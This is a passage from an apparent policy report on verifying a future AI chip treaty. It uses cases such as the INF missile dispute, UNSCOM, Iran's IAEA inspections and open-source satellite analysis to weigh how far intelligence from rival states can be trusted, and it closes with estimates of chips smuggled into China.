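Several NATO allies held back from endorsing the charge for years. They complained publicly that Washington had shown them too little, and Iraq played little part in that complaint. They were also cautious because endorsing the charge might cause the treaty to collapse, and they might then have to take new American missiles on their own territory. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so no neutral body could visit a launcher.

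Two disclosures helped in November 2018. The Dutch government told its parliament that its own intelligence services had confirmed the violation. The US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, then explained publicly how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

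On 4 December all the NATO foreign ministers declared that Russia had broken the treaty. The United States had announced in October that it intended to leave the treaty, so the allies' wish to stay united may have mattered as much as the evidence. The Dutch statement is the best sign that the evidence mattered too, because the Netherlands did not have to say it had checked for itself.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

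From November 2021 American officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. When a State Department spokesman said on 3 February 2022 that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence and reminded him of the claims about Iraq's weapons. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that he knew some people recalled earlier intelligence failures. He said that he had come to prevent a war, whereas Powell had argued for one.

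The French and German governments were the most important doubters among the allies. They accepted that Russian troops were massing, which commercial satellite pictures showed, but disagreed about what President Putin intended. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that the Americans had been right, and that French analysts had thought an invasion would cost Russia too much. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and damaging the economy. His motive was clearly different from that of a reporter who doubted the warnings because of Iraq.

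Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 changed their minds. The French had made a mistake similar to the American one over Iraq, interpreting the evidence to fit an assumption about a foreign leader. American officials correctly predicted the attack but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

### How much of the doubt came from Iraq

General trust in the United States fell quickly and sharply. In a March 2004 Pew poll, about four in five people in France and Germany, and more than half in Britain, said the war had made them less confident that the United States was trustworthy. But the question was about the whole war, not intelligence specifically. Some of those respondents had opposed the invasion while believing, as their governments' intelligence services did, that Iraq had weapons.

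Polls of this kind can't show how many people would have believed the later accusations if the 2003 Iraq failure had never happened. An experiment could get closer by giving randomly chosen groups the same accusation and reminding only some of them of 2003. It would still measure only the public's reaction, and officials who can read the intelligence may react differently.

In the four cases, the effect of the Iraq failure was clearest where the accuser was asking for military action and the audience was a parliament or the press. It was weakest in the dispute over the 9M729 missile, where the allies mainly wanted to see more evidence and protect a treaty. The accusations regained credibility in different ways: the Dutch used their own sources, UN inspectors collected samples in Syria, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved the Americans right. A government that reported a hidden cluster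 could seldom count on events to prove it right, so it would have to rely on inspectors and other states' sources.

### Accusing a state of hiding chips

An accuser should first say whether it has found a gap in the chip accounts or signs of an actual site. A gap of 150,000 chips justifies a request for records. Calling the gap a hidden cluster would require further evidence, such as a delivery address or an unexplained 200-megawatt power supply.

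The body should also be careful about treating secrecy as proof that a declaration is incomplete. Chinese buyers of banned chips have to hide their purchases from American customs, just as Iraq had to disguise its orders for rocket parts, but a state can still declare smuggled chips. Secrecy would be stronger evidence if the state also refused to let inspectors see chips that its own companies had bought legally.

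A government that makes an accusation should also disclose any disagreement among its own agencies. If its energy ministry thinks a building is an ordinary data centre and its intelligence service thinks it is a training cluster, other governments should hear both views and the reasons for them. The accuser could also say in advance what evidence would change its mind. For example, it might withdraw the charge if inspectors found no servers in the building and electricity records showed that the building had never drawn more than 5 megawatts. The CIA's theory about the tubes had no such test, because its analysts counted evidence against the theory as part of the deception.

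Timing an accusation is harder. In December 2002 American officials said they had not wanted to put their sources at risk before they could evaluate Iraq's declaration, according to DVIDS's *Iraq Declaration 'Totally Fails' to Meet U.N. Requirements*. An accuser also has reason to wait because a state that knows what others have found can declare only that. Once the declaration is in, there is much less reason to wait. NATO took more than four years to agree about the 9M729 missile, far longer than a hidden cluster would need to do its work.

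The accuser can gain some of that time by asking for less. Governments that would not support sanctions over a 60 per cent chance of cheating might well support a visit to one building, since a mistaken visit does an innocent state little harm. If the visit finds nothing, the accuser should publish that result and tell everyone who received the original report to stop relying on it. A known fabricator's claims about Iraq reached the Security Council because the Defense Intelligence Agency had not given recipients of his reports such a warning.

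## Intelligence supplied by rival states

A country's rival will often know more about its AI chips than any other foreign government, because rivals spend the most on watching each other. Under a chip treaty, the United States and China would each supply much of the evidence against the other. The accused state can distrust such evidence on three grounds.

A rival state may invent the intelligence it supplies, as someone forged the documents about Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It may pass on only some of what it has, such as a picture of servers arriving at a factory but not the picture of the same servers leaving a week later. It may also use the inspections to spy. Careful checking can expose a forgery, but it helps much less against selection, since every report the analysts check may be true. It doesn't help against spying, because the problem there is the inspectors' staff and equipment.

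### How inspections in Iraq became a cover for spying

UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, inspected Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons from 1991 to 1998. It had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad.

Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave traffic. Microwave beams run in narrow lines between hilltops, so aircraft and satellites have trouble picking them up. The relay stations gave the technicians an excuse to work where the beams could be intercepted. The intercepted messages had little to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the antennas. According to Gellman's sources,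 American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and decided it was worth taking.

The sources were anonymous, and Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe them. He said Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong there. But American spokesmen, who had denied such spying in January, would not repeat the denial in March.

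Washington did admit to a separate operation that UNSCOM had asked for. Inspectors used scanners to listen to the Iraqi security units that were hiding weapons material, and TIME reported that Israel's intelligence agency, the Mossad, supplied scanners. The United States gave UNSCOM the parts of the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, newspapers reported that this material helped the United States choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. The Clinton administration blamed Iraq, because the same units guarded the illegal weapons and the regime.

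This second operation is the more worrying precedent for chips because nobody had to break the rules. The inspectors needed the scanners, and the recordings were also useful for bombing. Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies, never let UNSCOM back in. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

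A chip treaty would put in place equipment far more sensitive than cameras. A tap on the network between chips, one of the layers RAND proposed, could show how large a training run is. A tap designed badly or in bad faith might also copy the model.

### The "alleged studies" and the 2011 report

Iran is the longest-running test of intelligence from rival states. The United States and Israel supplied much of the evidence against Iran and later bombed the country.

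In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that reportedly came from a laptop from Iran. The documents described a uranium conversion project, tests of high explosives, and work to fit what looked like a nuclear warhead into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. The agency called these activities the "alleged studies". In 2008 Iran said that the documents were forgeries. It accepted that some of the names and some of the explosives work were real, but said that the work had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It also complained that it could not examine the originals. The agency had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the suppliers had not allowed it to give Iran copies.

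The American journalist Gareth Porter, a sceptic, pointed out that the missile drawings showed an older nose cone than the one Iran flew in August 2004. This could mean that a forger didn't know about the new design, or that genuine engineers started work before the design changed.

On 8 November 2011 Amano sent member states a report with a long annex on the possible military side of Iran's nuclear programme. According to the trade weekly MEES, the report claimed that Iran appeared to have worked on designing a bomb and might still be doing secret research (*IAEA Claims Military Dimensions To Irans Nuclear Program* (2011)). The agency said its information came from more than ten member states as well as its own work. It found the information credible overall because the technical content, the people and the dates agreed.

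Agreement of this kind is good evidence against a careless forgery but weaker evidence against a careful one, because a careful forger would also try to make the names and dates match. The number of states that agree matters less than it seems, because several could be repeating one source, for example if their intelligence services all heard from the same freight clerk.

One claim in the annex could be tested. Member states had told the agency that Iran built a large steel chamber for explosives experiments at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. The agency asked to visit the building in early 2012, but Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed demolition and earthworks around it. When samples were taken in September 2015, inspectors saw no chamber. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. The results also did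 not support Iran's account that it had used the building to store chemicals, and the agency said the work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The claim about the chamber remains unconfirmed, largely because Iran delayed access and altered the site.

### The leaked graph

In November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph said to show Iranian calculations of the energy released by a nuclear explosion. The AP said officials from "a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had leaked it. Within days, two physicists wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the figures for power and energy could not both be right, because they disagreed by a factor of many thousands. They thought the graph was either sloppy work or a hoax.

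Hibbs argued at the time that nobody outside knew enough about the document to draw conclusions from it. He believed the IAEA had probably seen it before the leak and had argued internally about whether it was genuine. Diplomats in Vienna speculated that Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to obstruct negotiations with Iran. Amano would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had it.

An error does not prove forgery, since real scientists make mistakes and their notes can include drafts. The leak still did harm because it gave Iran an easy example of dubious evidence and showed that at least one government would use such material in the press when that suited its policy. One unreliable shipping list could do the same damage to a body verifying chip declarations, even if that body had never relied on the list.

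### The archive and the uranium traces

On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of documents on nuclear weapons work out of Iran. Days later the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Israel gave the documents to the IAEA, and in September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not asked Iran any questions about them. He also said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, had held nuclear equipment and material.

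Turquzabad was an unusually clean test, because the accuser had publicly named the site before any inspector went there. The IAEA took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles. In 2020 it asked for access to two other sites, at Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused, objecting that "merely forwarding some papers based on the intelligence services' fabricated information" gave the agency no right to ask. That June the Board of Governors called on Iran to provide access, with Russia and China voting against. According to *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), an essay by two Russian diplomats in Vienna, it was the first safeguards resolution in almost ten years to need a vote. Iran then let the inspectors in.

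Inspectors found processed uranium at both sites, so they had now found it at all three places they could sample (IAEA, 2025). Iran had cleared the ground years earlier at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. The agency's 2020 reports did not mention the Israeli archive, but Maslov and Ustinov attribute the requests for access to it, and most observers agree.

Uranium particles show that uranium was present, but give little indication of why. Iran suggested sabotage, and in 2023 it offered an explanation for the particles at Marivan that the agency accepted as possible. On 31 May 2025 the agency concluded that the other three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the agency's findings (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). Iran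 said that the report relied on forged Israeli documents. Even if forged documents had led inspectors to the sites, they would not explain the uranium found there.

The table compares the main claims with what inspectors found.

| Supplied claim | What inspectors found on site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret enrichment plant at Fordow (revealed by the United States, Britain and France, 2009) | An unfinished enrichment plant, which Iran had declared days before the announcement | Confirmed |
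| Nuclear equipment or material at Turquzabad (Israel, 2018) | Uranium particles, but not the equipment | Largely confirmed |
| Undeclared work at Varamin and Marivan | Uranium particles at both; possible innocent explanation at Marivan | Partly confirmed |
| Undeclared work at Lavisan-Shian | Iran had cleared the site | Could not be tested there |
| Explosives chamber at Parchin | No chamber, two uranium particles, heavily altered building | Not confirmed |
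| Warhead design in the "alleged studies" | No site to inspect | Rests on documents |
| Graph leaked in 2012 | No site to inspect | Not confirmed, with a known error |

The tips that proved right all concerned places, where laboratory tests could detect uranium. The claims still in dispute mostly concern designs and intentions. Earlier tips about places were less accurate, though. In 2007 the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to diplomats at the IAEA, most of the American intelligence the agency had received on Iran since 2002 had proved wrong. The table also leaves out tips that the agency rejected in private, so it probably makes the suppliers look more accurate than they were.

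### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. According to the IAEA, it did so because Iran had failed to explain the uranium particles, to say where the material and contaminated equipment had gone, and to meet reporting duties such as giving early notice of new facilities. Intelligence had probably led inspectors to the sites, but the Board based its finding on the inspectors' samples and Iran's answers.

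Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. An agreement on resuming inspections was signed in Cairo in September, but Iran declared it void on 20 November 2025, according to a later IAEA report as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again.

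On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, eight states abstained and 23 supported it (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). That can't be true of the original finding of non-compliance, which came the day before the first attack, but it better describes the current dispute over access.

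That dispute concerns far more uranium than the traces did. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that before the attacks Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has not accounted for it since. It has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, which made the agency "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

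The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's Board (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran cited its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

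Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that people mistakenly connect the agency's reports with the attacks because they came so close together. The timing is weak evidence that the reports caused the attacks, which Israel must have planned long before. But other governments can see that Iran let inspectors take samples, the samples supported an accusation, and the accusers then bombed Iran. A state asked to declare the address and power supply of every data centre may worry that its declaration will be used as a target list, even if it has nothing to hide. The attacks also reduced what the agency knew, because it had been measuring Iran's enriched uranium until they began.

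### The quarrel over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Objections to the IAEA's use of foreign intelligence predate the Iranian case. In late 1991 Blix proposed a unit of two specialists, reporting to him, who would receive intelligence from member states and advise him whether to use it. Western governments agreed, but many developing countries in the Group of 77 bloc feared that the agency would become another Interpol, supplied by national intelligence services. According to Maslov and Ustinov, the Board's 1992 decisions on completeness did not settle Blix's request that all states share what they knew.

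The argument returned in 2012 over the state-level concept, the IAEA's practice of planning inspections for a country as a whole instead of facility by facility. Advisers had called this approach "information-driven safeguards" because the alternative, "risk-informed", might suggest subjective judgments. Russian diplomats began to say "intelligence-driven" instead. Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, traces part of the anger to the Board's finding against Syria, which rested in large part on American intelligence. Russia accused the agency's staff of deciding things "behind closed doors". Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said the United States wanted to use such safeguards to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

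An IAEA report in August 2013 made matters worse. One senior official told diplomats that the state-level concept differed from the previous system, and another told them it was the same. Some governments also suspected that the concept would indirectly give the agency inspection powers they had not accepted. Tero Varjoranta, who became head of the safeguards department that October, spent most of the next year collecting governments' questions and answering them in technical meetings. The 2014 report was much longer and described how the agency handles intelligence, and even some critics received it well. By the end of 2019 the agency had state-level plans for 131 states.

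The agency mainly replied that it still based its conclusions primarily on states' accounts and its own inspections, and that it checked whatever outsiders sent. This is a good answer to the charge that outsiders invent intelligence, but it does not address the problem that they share it selectively, as when the United States stays silent about its allies.

Russia wanted a stricter rule under which the agency could use third-party information in planning inspections or drawing conclusions only if it was ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. Western governments called this micromanagement. Christopher Ford, then an American Assistant Secretary of State, said that Russia was trying to undermine the agency's ability to evaluate all available information. Both sides had interests at stake, since Russia was protecting friends such as Syria, and Washington wanted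 the agency to take American intelligence into account.

Former officials have found some common ground. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a joint Russian and American project whose participants included a former senior American diplomat, recommends that the agency base its conclusions on its own work, and that its staff describe to the Board the information behind a conclusion and be ready to defend it there. This is close to the Russian position on conclusions, but it leaves the agency free to follow up a secret tip. The recommendation would still be hard to apply when a full description of the information would identify an informant.

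### How much to discount a biased accuser

The earlier calculation can account for the suspicion that an accuser is making things up. In that example, an honest intelligence service reported 60 per cent of hidden stocks and wrongly accused 10 per cent of innocent states, so one report raised the chance of a hidden stock from 20 to 60 per cent.

Suppose a rival accuses 60 per cent of states that have a hidden stock of chips and 30 per cent of those that don't. If 200 of 1,000 states have a hidden stock, the rival makes 120 true accusations and 240 false ones. Only a third of its accusations are true, so one accusation raises the chance that a state has a hidden stock from 20 to 33 per cent.

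If the rival were so biased that it would accuse an innocent state 60 per cent of the time, as often as a guilty one, its report would be worthless as evidence, even if the accusation were true.

The 33 per cent figure is slightly too low if the rival sometimes invents charges when its spies find nothing, because some of those charges would happen to be against guilty states. To accuse innocent states 30 per cent of the time, the rival would have to invent a charge in about 22 per cent of the cases where its spies found nothing. It would then accuse guilty states about 69 per cent of the time instead of 60, and one report would raise the chance of guilt to 36 per cent. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the 30 per cent figure itself.

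Analysts could estimate how often an accuser's charges are false from its past record, but the Iranian case shows that they would need separate records for different kinds of claim. Claims about sites named after 2018 were mostly confirmed, claims about sites named earlier mostly were not, and claims about designs could hardly be tested. An accuser's motives also change, since a government about to leave a treaty has more reason to exaggerate than one trying to save it.

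### Accusations over chips

American officials have accused Chinese companies on evidence that outsiders could not see. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told reporters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain banned chips. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used legally bought H800s, a weaker chip. In February 2026 another unnamed official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and declined to say how the government got this information.

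China has mostly responded by criticising the export controls without addressing the facts. Its embassy in Washington answered the February claim by objecting to the overstretching of national security and the politicising of trade, and did not say whether the chips were there. China has no duty to account for them to the United States, so its silence about a company's purchases is weak evidence of guilt. Under a declaration treaty it would have that duty, and the alleged location, Inner Mongolia, is specific enough that China could answer by naming the data centre and the chips it holds.

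China also distrusts American technology. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks from "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market that Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell there again. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

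The Chinese claim should also be discounted, because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and so had a motive to raise the alarm whether or not it had found anything. Its suspicion had some basis, though. A bill introduced in Congress that May would have required exported advanced chips to include a way of checking their location. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported the secret trackers in server shipments. The trackers were not in the chips, so they did not confirm the Chinese claim, but they showed that American authorities were willing to hide devices in such shipments.

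Proposals for verifying a treaty depend on such features. A function that reports a chip's location to an international body looks much like a backdoor to a government that believes the body or the manufacturer answers to Washington. China would probably accept it only on chips its own engineers could examine, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese design.

### What could reduce the distrust

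Handing over the raw evidence is the most direct safeguard against fabrication. It was enough to expose the Niger letters as forgeries, and the dispute over the "alleged studies" lasted longer partly because Iran could not see the originals. A verifying body should ask for the original file rather than a summary, and for when and by what route the supplier obtained it. Suppliers will often refuse, since originals may reveal the source. Raw evidence can also be false, as the graph may have been. For chips, it would be most useful when it can be checked against independent records. If a rival supplies the serial numbers of 200 servers, for example, the manufacturer can say whether it made them and who bought them.

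Another idea is to require reports from suppliers in opposing blocs, because a report against a friend is hard to explain by malice. Suppose a service friendly to the accused state would report an undeclared stock of chips only 15 per cent of the time if the stock existed, because its government usually blocks such reports, and 1 per cent of the time if it did not. Its report would be fifteen times as likely if the stock existed, and would raise the estimated chance of a stock from 20 to 79 per cent, more than an unbiased service's report would.

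Requiring reports from both the rival and the friend before the body could act, however, would protect cheats. If the two worked independently, the body would act on only 9 per cent of real stocks (60 per cent of 15 per cent). Either bloc could also block an inspection by staying silent. A treaty should give heavy weight to a report from the other side without requiring one.

The body could also act only on what its inspectors can confirm. This rule is too strict for a first visit, since inspectors cannot confirm a report about a building without going there, but it makes much more sense for accusations. A rival's report would then justify questions or a visit, and only the inspectors' findings or the state's refusal to cooperate would justify an accusation. The Board's June 2025 decision came close to this standard, whereas the 2011 annex relied much more on information from states.

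Inspectors can undo most of the damage that bias does to an estimate. Suppose the rival's report has raised the chance that the named factory holds hidden servers from 20 to 33 per cent, and that a prompt visit would find any such servers 90 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the rival's record gets worse. If the accused state delays them for a month, so that a visit would find hidden servers only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 20 per cent again. The same problem arose at Parchin. The rule therefore works only if delay is itself penalised, because otherwise the accused state will always delay.

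None of these remedies stops suppliers from choosing which states to report on. The body could reduce this problem by selecting some sites itself, at random or from electricity data, so that a supplier's silence about an ally would not keep inspectors away. Random visits would rarely find a hidden cluster, but they would make it harder to argue that only one side's enemies are searched.

Protection against spying has to cover the equipment. The body should employ its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did, and let no single government build or maintain its devices. For each network tap, it could bring two identical units, let the inspected state choose which one to install, and let that state's engineers take the other apart. A supplier that hid an antenna in its devices would then have an even chance of being caught at every site. Ekeus doubted the relay story because of a similar check, since Iraqi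 technicians kept opening the stations. If Gellman's sources were right, those technicians missed the antennas for years, so the inspected state's engineers would need enough time and the full design documents to compare with what they find.

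## Independent open-source analysts as challengers

Accusations between rival governments would be easier to judge if someone outside both could check them. Open-source analysts try to do this with material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, customs records, government tenders, company filings and social media posts. They work at research institutes, charities, universities and newspapers, and a few are hobbyists. They can't inspect facilities or compel a state to answer questions. But they usually have no informant to protect, so they can publish their whole argument, and readers can check it by repeating the work.

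### How a picture becomes a claim

An analyst usually starts with a lead, such as a tender for servers or a company's announcement of a new campus. The analyst then finds the exact site, often by matching a bend in a road in a ground photograph to an overhead image. Older images show when the site changed, and permits or trade records may explain why. The analyst then publishes the coordinates, dates and reasoning, and other people look for mistakes.

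Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, illustrates these steps clearly. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and some of its cooling fans had coloured fringes in the images. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so only turning fans leave fringes. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers but no visible vapour above them, so the analysts didn't count it as running until May, when its fans were turning. Three buildings were running by August.

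Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the servers draw 170 megawatts. It then assumed that they use two models of Huawei's Ascend chip, which gave 81,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts can see the fans, but the number of chips depends on a judgment about what Huawei installed. At the power use assumed earlier for H100s, 170 megawatts would run at least 125,000 of them. Pictures are even weaker evidence of who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a second campus in the same region, names ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, only as a possible owner.

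The method has had some outside testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that estimates from cooling equipment at Colossus, the data centre that the American company xAI built in Memphis, ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. This review is not fully independent, because its author had also worked on Epoch AI's project. It also says that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since the buildings may look too ordinary. Huawei's site was easy to find because an official ceremony marked the start of work.

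### Natanz, and who supplied it

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. There was reason to doubt the group, because it wanted to bring down the Iranian government and was the political arm of the People's Mujahedin, an armed opposition movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation.

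In December 2002, David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial satellite pictures of Natanz. It concluded that Iran was probably building a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei visited the site in February 2003 and saw centrifuges.

The source of the exiles' information is disputed. They credit their own network inside Iran, while several journalists have reported that it came from Israeli intelligence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher in California, has argued that American intelligence already knew about the site and had told the IAEA. More than one of these accounts could be true. If Israel was the source, the best-known success of non-governmental disclosure relied on information leaked by a government.

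Albright's pictures still had value because readers could judge them without trusting the exiles, whose success in 2002 would have been a poor reason to believe them in 2015. In February of that year the group said there was a secret underground enrichment site in Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3, and showed a photograph of a heavy door. Within days other open-source analysts found the photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sold such doors.

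Iran had also not yet breached its duty to declare Natanz, because its arrangements with the IAEA at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It had broken its agreement in other ways. A chip treaty would also have to set when declarations are due. If states had to declare a data centre only once the chips were in it, an analyst could publish an accurate picture of a half-built hall without proving a violation.

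### Silos in China and missile bases in North Korea

In June 2021 Lewis and his colleague Decker Eveleth identified about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in western China. Eveleth knew from pictures of a training range that Chinese builders put an inflatable dome over each hole, so he searched images from the American satellite company Planet Labs for more domes. Two other analysts, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, reported a second field near Hami in July, and a researcher at a US Air Force institute found a third in August. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. The Pentagon's annual report that autumn confirmed all three fields.

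American intelligence had evidently seen them first, since US Strategic Command wrote on its official Twitter account that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. Outside analysts therefore told Washington little it didn't know, but they gave other governments a great deal of new information that those governments could check.

The pictures showed silos but not missiles, and China could have left many of the silos empty. Pictures of a data hall likewise don't show how many chips are inside. Silos were also much easier to find than chips would be, because very little else in a desert looks like rows of identical domes about three kilometres apart.

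Open-source analysts had less success in challenging North Korea. In November 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said it had located 13 of roughly 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases. *The New York Times* reported the finding as a sign of deception, five months after Kim Jong Un had met President Trump in Singapore. South Korea's presidential office answered that South Korea and the United States already knew about the bases and that North Korea had never promised to close them.

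Few people disputed that the North Korean missile bases existed, but the main picture, of a base at Sakkanmol, dated from March 2018, before Trump and Kim met. The bigger problem was the word "undeclared", which suggested a duty to declare that North Korea did not have for its missiles. Published claims about hidden Chinese chips can mislead in the same way today, because no state is yet required to declare its chips.

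### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

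The researchers made the estimate in two ways. First, they took their tally of public allegations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced it to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each handles in a year. For both methods, a computer repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain numbers to produce a range of possible totals. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

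The first result depends mainly on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI estimates this share at about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80. Nobody has measured it, and the researchers relied partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the share assumed to be detected. A rough calculation can use the midpoints of the researchers' ranges, which put three-quarters of the chips in the alleged Super Micro scheme and half of those missing from Megaspeed in China. Adding the smaller cases and subtracting 20 per cent for false reports leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents detected. If that is 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If it is 25 per cent, the total is 600,000, and if it is 10 per cent, 1.5 million.

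The report's assumptions are public, so readers can find minor errors, such as a footnote that gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 60 per cent instead of 10 to 80. Readers can also see that Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 90 per cent of the tally. Nvidia says it has identified substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, and if it is right, the tally shrinks by almost 40 per cent.

The two routes are not fully independent, because several smugglers appear in both and both rely on newspaper investigations. The researchers averaged the two sets of random draws, which narrowed the range and raised its lower end to 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the separate estimates. The extra precision is justified only if the errors in the two routes are unrelated. They are probably related, so 180,000 may be a safer lower limit.

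Three other estimates are close together partly because they are versions of one calculation, so they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS (2025) calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria built his own total on that figure, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method of counting sellers.

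### What the estimate could say about a declaration

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power publicly alleged to have been smuggled into China equals about a quarter of what the country bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding smuggled chips gives a national total of between 1.5 and 2.8 million at the end of 2025.

If China had declared 1.2 million at that date, the declaration would have looked badly incomplete. A declaration of 1.7 million would have fitted the estimate even if China had another 150,000 in a hidden cluster, because the estimate's range spans almost nine times that number. An estimate like this can show that a declaration leaves out smuggled chips altogether, but it can't reveal one missing site.

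Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price in the Shanghai customs entry, about $264,000 a server, the difference would buy about 12,000 servers, or 97,000 chips. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could one country counting goods in transit when the other doesn't. If it is smuggling, Beijing would have trouble claiming in a declaration that it didn't know about the imports, because they appear in China's own customs figures.

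A rise in trade is harder to interpret than a gap. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, Malaysia might have been building data centres or passing the machines on to China.

### Small traced totals

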